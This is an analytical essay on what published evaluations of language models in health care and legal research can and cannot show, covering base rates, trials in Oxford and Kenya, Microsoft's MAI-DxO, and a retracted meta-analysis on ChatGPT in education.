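Savage and colleagues report that DPO improved two small models' answers to exam questions. Even if all their numbers are correct, a hospital couldn't tell from them whether either model would help its patients. That depends on which model the hospital installs, what patients write, who uses the model, what happens to the patients, and how often the model causes harm. Most published studies provide evidence on only one or two of these points.

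### From a test score to a benefit

Suppose a hospital wants a model to flag urgent messages, and a published study reports that a model found 90% of them. The hospital can expect a benefit based on that result only if five conditions hold.

- Same model: the hospital has to run the version, prompt and settings that the researchers tested, though companies sometimes change a model without changing its name.
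- Same cases: its messages have to resemble the test messages, both in how often they are urgent and in how clearly patients describe their symptoms.
- Same users: its nurses have to respond to the flags as the people in the study did.
- An outcome that matters: the researchers have to have measured something patients would care about, such as how long people with chest pain waited for a call. Agreement with a physician's labels is only a proxy for that.
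- An acceptable rate of harm: serious mistakes have to be rare enough for the job, compared with the mistakes that staff make now.

A model with a good score can still bring patients little benefit. If it flags 90% of urgent messages and nurses promptly call 70% of those patients, 63% of urgent patients get a prompt call (0.9 × 0.7). If nurses already called 60% promptly without the model, the benefit is 3 percentage points.

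The last condition needs the most data. If a model harms a share $p$ of patients, the probability of seeing no harm among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a study with no observed harm can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If physicians read 200 replies and find none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a hospital that sends 50,000 replies a year would send 750 dangerous ones.

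### When most messages are not urgent

Many test sets contain equal numbers of urgent and routine cases, but few clinics receive messages in that proportion. The difference changes how far staff can trust a flag. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of urgent messages) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90% of the others unflagged). If a share $q$ of all messages is urgent, the share of flags that are right is

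$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 messages.

| Share urgent | Urgent messages flagged | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. But when only 5% of messages are urgent, two in three flags are false alarms, because there are so many more routine messages to flag by mistake. For 90% of flags to be right in that clinic, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5% while still finding as many urgent messages.

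Whether 32% is good enough depends on what the hospital does with a flag. If a nurse reads flagged messages first, she finds 45 of the 50 urgent ones among the first 140, which is a big improvement on reading 1,000 in order of arrival. If the model instead tells every flagged patient to go to the emergency department, it sends 95 people there unnecessarily.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too, especially if the test left out ambiguous messages, as the one by Savage and colleagues did.

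### What studies measure

Of 519 health care evaluations of language models published between January 2022 and February 2024, only 5% used real patient data. The others relied on exam questions, invented cases or questions written by experts. Accuracy was measured in 95% of the evaluations, but practical matters of deployment were considered in under 5%. These figures cover early research after ChatGPT's release and may well be out of date.

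A later review suggests that the focus on accuracy continued at least through 2024. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) covers 247 studies from a search in January 2025. Of these, 57.9% gave figures for accuracy, 9.3% for control of harmful information, and 6.9% for robustness. Two studies gave figures for privacy and none for security.

The review's categories are rough. The reviewers sorted measures by keyword, with help from GPT-5 mini, and counted terms such as "concise" and "comprehensive" under fairness and inclusiveness. Their figure of 37.7% for that category is therefore poor evidence that researchers checked whether models treat different groups of patients equally. The reviewers also counted only numerical results, so a study that discussed privacy only in words didn't count. The figure for accuracy is lower than in the earlier set, probably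 because of this stricter counting rather than a change in research.

Data on patient outcomes are scarce even for AI tools that clinics already use. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found patient-level outcomes in 5 of its 11 studies. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Both sources cover AI tools in general, so neither gives a rate for language models.

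### What authors claim

Authors are more careful about deployment claims than critics sometimes suggest. Lai and colleagues counted claims in 440 evaluations of models that help with literature reviews. Authors claimed that a model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of the evaluations and qualified 93.3% of those claims, which leaves about 14 evaluations (3%) with an unqualified claim. Across all the evaluations, authors made 837 claims of any kind and 693 caveats. Lai and colleagues also found that hardly any studies reported protecting their test sets from leaks.

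These studies concern tasks such as screening articles, where a mistake is less dangerous than in a clinic, so the percentages may not hold for patient care. Even a qualified claim can be too strong. For example, "With appropriate oversight, the model could support triage" depends on a person catching the model's mistakes, which the study may never have tested.

Qualifications can also drop out when someone summarizes a paper, or when researchers pool many small studies into one confident average.

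### How a retracted analysis reached a wide audience

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies on ChatGPT and learning in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. They concluded that ChatGPT improved students' performance, perception of learning and higher-order thinking. They also wrote that "governments could introduce policies to promote the integration of ChatGPT into education".

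The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publication. By the time GovTech reported the retraction in *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), readers had accessed the paper 492,000 times and other publications had cited it 270 times. *Forbes* had also put it on a list of AI papers that everyone should read.

The journal's *Retraction Note* (2026) gives the editor's reason as "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. It credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with first raising the concerns, and says the authors did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. It doesn't explain what the discrepancies were, so readers can't tell whether they came from copying errors, wrong calculations or something else.

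Outside critics have raised more specific objections, but these aren't the journal's stated grounds. About 11 months before the *GovTech* article, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi pointed out that Wang and Fan hadn't assessed the quality of the 51 studies. In 33 of them, fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT. The education researcher Ben Williamson describes several other critiques in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post republished by the National Education Policy Center. In one of these critiques, Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and another. They concluded that most had compared ChatGPT classes with control classes that also differed in other ways, such as the teaching method.

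This is the problem of missing baselines again, and pooling such studies makes the average more precise but leaves the bias in place.

Other analyses suggest that the weakness extends beyond one paper. František Bartoš and colleagues examined nearly 70 meta-analyses of AI and learning and found publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. They find it plausible that AI helps students learn, but don't think the evidence justifies policy recommendations. Williamson doesn't name a government that acted on the retracted paper, so the case shows how widely advice based on weak evidence can spread, but not that it changed a policy.

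Reviews of research in health care can have similar faults. Yarar, Addis and colleagues, in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), assessed 42 systematic reviews and rated their quality as very poor. They also couldn't determine how many of the underlying studies appeared in more than one review, so several reviews that reach the same conclusion may all rest on the same few studies. The reviews covered researchers' and clinicians' concerns about language models, not the models' performance, but the same caution applies to reviews of performance.

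### Microsoft's test on simulated cases

Better-designed studies now test some of the later conditions. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents ask for information about a case, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the main results.

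| Who made the diagnosis | 304 complex cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians, with textbooks and online references | 36% | not given |
| Physicians, without references | 22% | not given |
| Physicians, conditions not specified | not given | 47% |

This is a much better test of diagnosis than a multiple-choice exam, because the system must select which questions to ask and when to stop. Its lead of 47 percentage points on the complex cases is too large to attribute to chance or a slightly unfair prompt.

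The size of the lead still depends on the comparison. Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the physicians were generalists working individually, while hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. The complex cases were published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, so readers should also check how many appeared after the underlying models' training ended.

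The emergency cases are closer to ordinary clinical work. They came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at the same hospital and compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That will show whether the system works with real patients, but not whether the results hold at other hospitals.

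Microsoft's study didn't measure patient outcomes, and its cost figures are estimates for tests in a simulation, not hospital bills. Microsoft announced the work as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), while Fox News' headline, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), included the main limitation, that the test was simulated.

### When members of the public use a chatbot

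Unlike simulated cases, which supply the right facts when the system asks for them, real people forget symptoms, leave them out or misunderstand the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomized trial of 1,298 British adults, run at Oxford between August and October 2024 and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. One group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The other three groups each used a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

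When researchers gave them the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the others would have. Chatbot users were also no better than the others at choosing what to do.

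In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details. The rest of the fall, more than 34 points, came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. A typical conversation contained about two suggestions, only a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

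The chatbots made mistakes too. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario had no clear relationship to those of real users.

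The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or panic. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions that people could look up elsewhere. But the comparison between groups was fair, because the study assigned chatbots at random and gave everyone the same kinds of scenario.

### When clinicians use a model with patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on real patients in Kenya and followed up what happened to them. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that physicians do in richer countries. About half of those in the trial had a model that read their notes during the consultation and offered advice, at about four US cents per patient.

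The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers instead estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other. If treatment failed more often there for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear benefit, and the researchers conclude that any real effect is probably modest.

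The study lost 61 patients to follow-up in the tool group and 29 in the other, which adds some uncertainty because the groups differed by only eight treatment failures. The missing patients would matter only if many of them had got worse, which is plausible because people whose treatment fails may well go to another clinic.

The tool did improve intermediate measures. Experts reviewed 2,000 records and found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the tool group. The odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. A study that measured only these outcomes would have reported a clear success. Better records may eventually lead to better health, but in this trial they did not measurably do so within two weeks.

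Part of the reason may be how clinicians responded, which a more accurate model would not fix. Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the tool's most serious alerts. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts thought the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore it was unjustified in 71.6%.

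The assistance "was safe" according to the abstract, but the discussion includes a warning that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Even with no such harm attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be about 0.6 per 1,000 by the formula above. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group to show that a difference as small as 14 against 17 was real.

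### How well supervision catches mistakes

Hospitals often answer safety concerns by promising that a clinician will check the model's output. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of a similar tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, gives a rare measurement of how well this works. Physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians had kept 67 of those recommendations (58%) in the final record.

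In 118 records, the tool's advice also fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes. That is more than 67, but subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give the net benefit, because the mistakes may have differed in severity. The study also had no comparison group, and a recommendation in a record doesn't prove that the patient came to harm.

The same physicians judged that 99% of the tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines. A hospital that saw only this figure would expect about one problem in 100 records rather than eight.

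### Legal tools sold as avoiding hallucination

Lawyers have less evidence of this kind to go on. *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), the best-known test of commercial products, put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a database of legal documents before they answer. The companies had marketed such tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations.

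The legal research tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, depending on the product. GPT-4, which answered without searching a legal database, did worse. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. A company could therefore truthfully promise that every citation links to a real document, even if its tool hallucinates by this definition. As with references in medical papers, a real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one.

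These percentages don't measure how often the tools err in ordinary legal work, because the researchers deliberately included difficult questions, such as ones based on a false premise, and lawyers may ask fewer of those. As with urgent messages, the overall error rate depends on the mix of questions. But the results are enough to reject a claim that a tool doesn't hallucinate, since even a few clear failures would disprove it.

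The study also tested the tools alone, so it can't show how many mistakes a lawyer would catch, how long checking would take, or whether clients would get better advice. The companies have had time to improve their products since the tests in 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be used to choose between today's versions.

### Whether old failures still count

Most negative results are also open to the strong objection that they come from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are far less capable than current ones. *IT之家* reports that much of MAI-DxO's performance came from improvements in the underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. A hospital that rejects a new model because an old one failed may deny its patients a benefit.

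Favourable results also go out of date, however. A new version may fix known mistakes but introduce others, or phrase its advice in a way that nurses trust too much. A company can't reasonably dismiss the Oxford trial as too old to count against a new model while citing a favourable study of the same age.

How much a better model would help depends on where the old one failed. In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about 5 points. The large losses happened in conversation. A newer model might reduce them by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people would do better with them, which only another test with people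 can settle.

Such a test needn't be expensive. The Oxford team paid each of its 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff and computing. The scenarios and scoring already exist, so a company that believes its new model has solved the problem could repeat the trial for much less than the cost of training the model.

### Which decisions the evidence can support

How much evidence a hospital needs depends on what it plans to let the model do. The table lists four kinds of evidence and the decisions each can reasonably support for a task where mistakes could hurt someone.

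| Evidence | Decision it can support |
|---|---|
| Exam scores or invented cases | Choosing which models to test further |
| A blinded test on the hospital's own past messages, with the usual share of urgent ones | A pilot in which staff work as normal and nobody acts on the model's output |
| A study of staff using the model in real work, including how many of its mistakes they miss | Supervised use for that task, with monitoring |
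| A randomized trial that measures patient outcomes and is large enough to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious harm | Unsupervised use for that task |

The study by Savage and colleagues belongs near the top. Its triage messages came from real patients, but at a different clinic, and one physician labelled them all. Microsoft's results justify its planned hospital study. The Kenyan trial supports supervised use in similar clinics, mainly to improve records. The Oxford trial is evidence against giving the public the three models it tested as medical advisers, but it does not settle the question for newer models.

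A pilot has to be larger than one might expect. If 5% of messages are urgent, 1,000 messages contain only about 50 urgent ones. If the model finds 45 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. To narrow that to 3 points on either side, the hospital would need nearly 400 urgent messages, or about 7,700 messages in total. It can collect these easily by running the model in the background, but someone also has to label the messages the model didn't flag.

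If staff will check the model's drafts, the hospital has to test the staff as well as the model. Suppose 2% of the drafts contain a dangerous mistake and staff miss 58% of those, as the Kenyan clinicians did. About 1.2% of the replies that patients receive would then be dangerous, or 580 a year in a hospital that sends 50,000. The hospital can estimate its own staff's miss rate by adding a few drafts with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the staff correct, as long as it stops the uncorrected ones before they reach a patient.

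Requiring a randomized trial before any unsupervised use delays access for people who have few doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, roughly a tenth of the average in rich countries. Where the alternative to a chatbot is no advice, a model with a known error rate may be better than waiting years for a perfect study. The Oxford trial is a reason for caution even there, since people without a chatbot did at least as well using a search engine or their own knowledge. The model should be compared with what patients would otherwise do, and a small trial can make that comparison.

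Weaker evidence is enough when the stakes are lower. A model that drafts appointment reminders could reasonably work alone after a good pilot, because a wrong date is easy to notice and correct. Using the same model to tell patients whether chest pain needs urgent care would require much stronger evidence.
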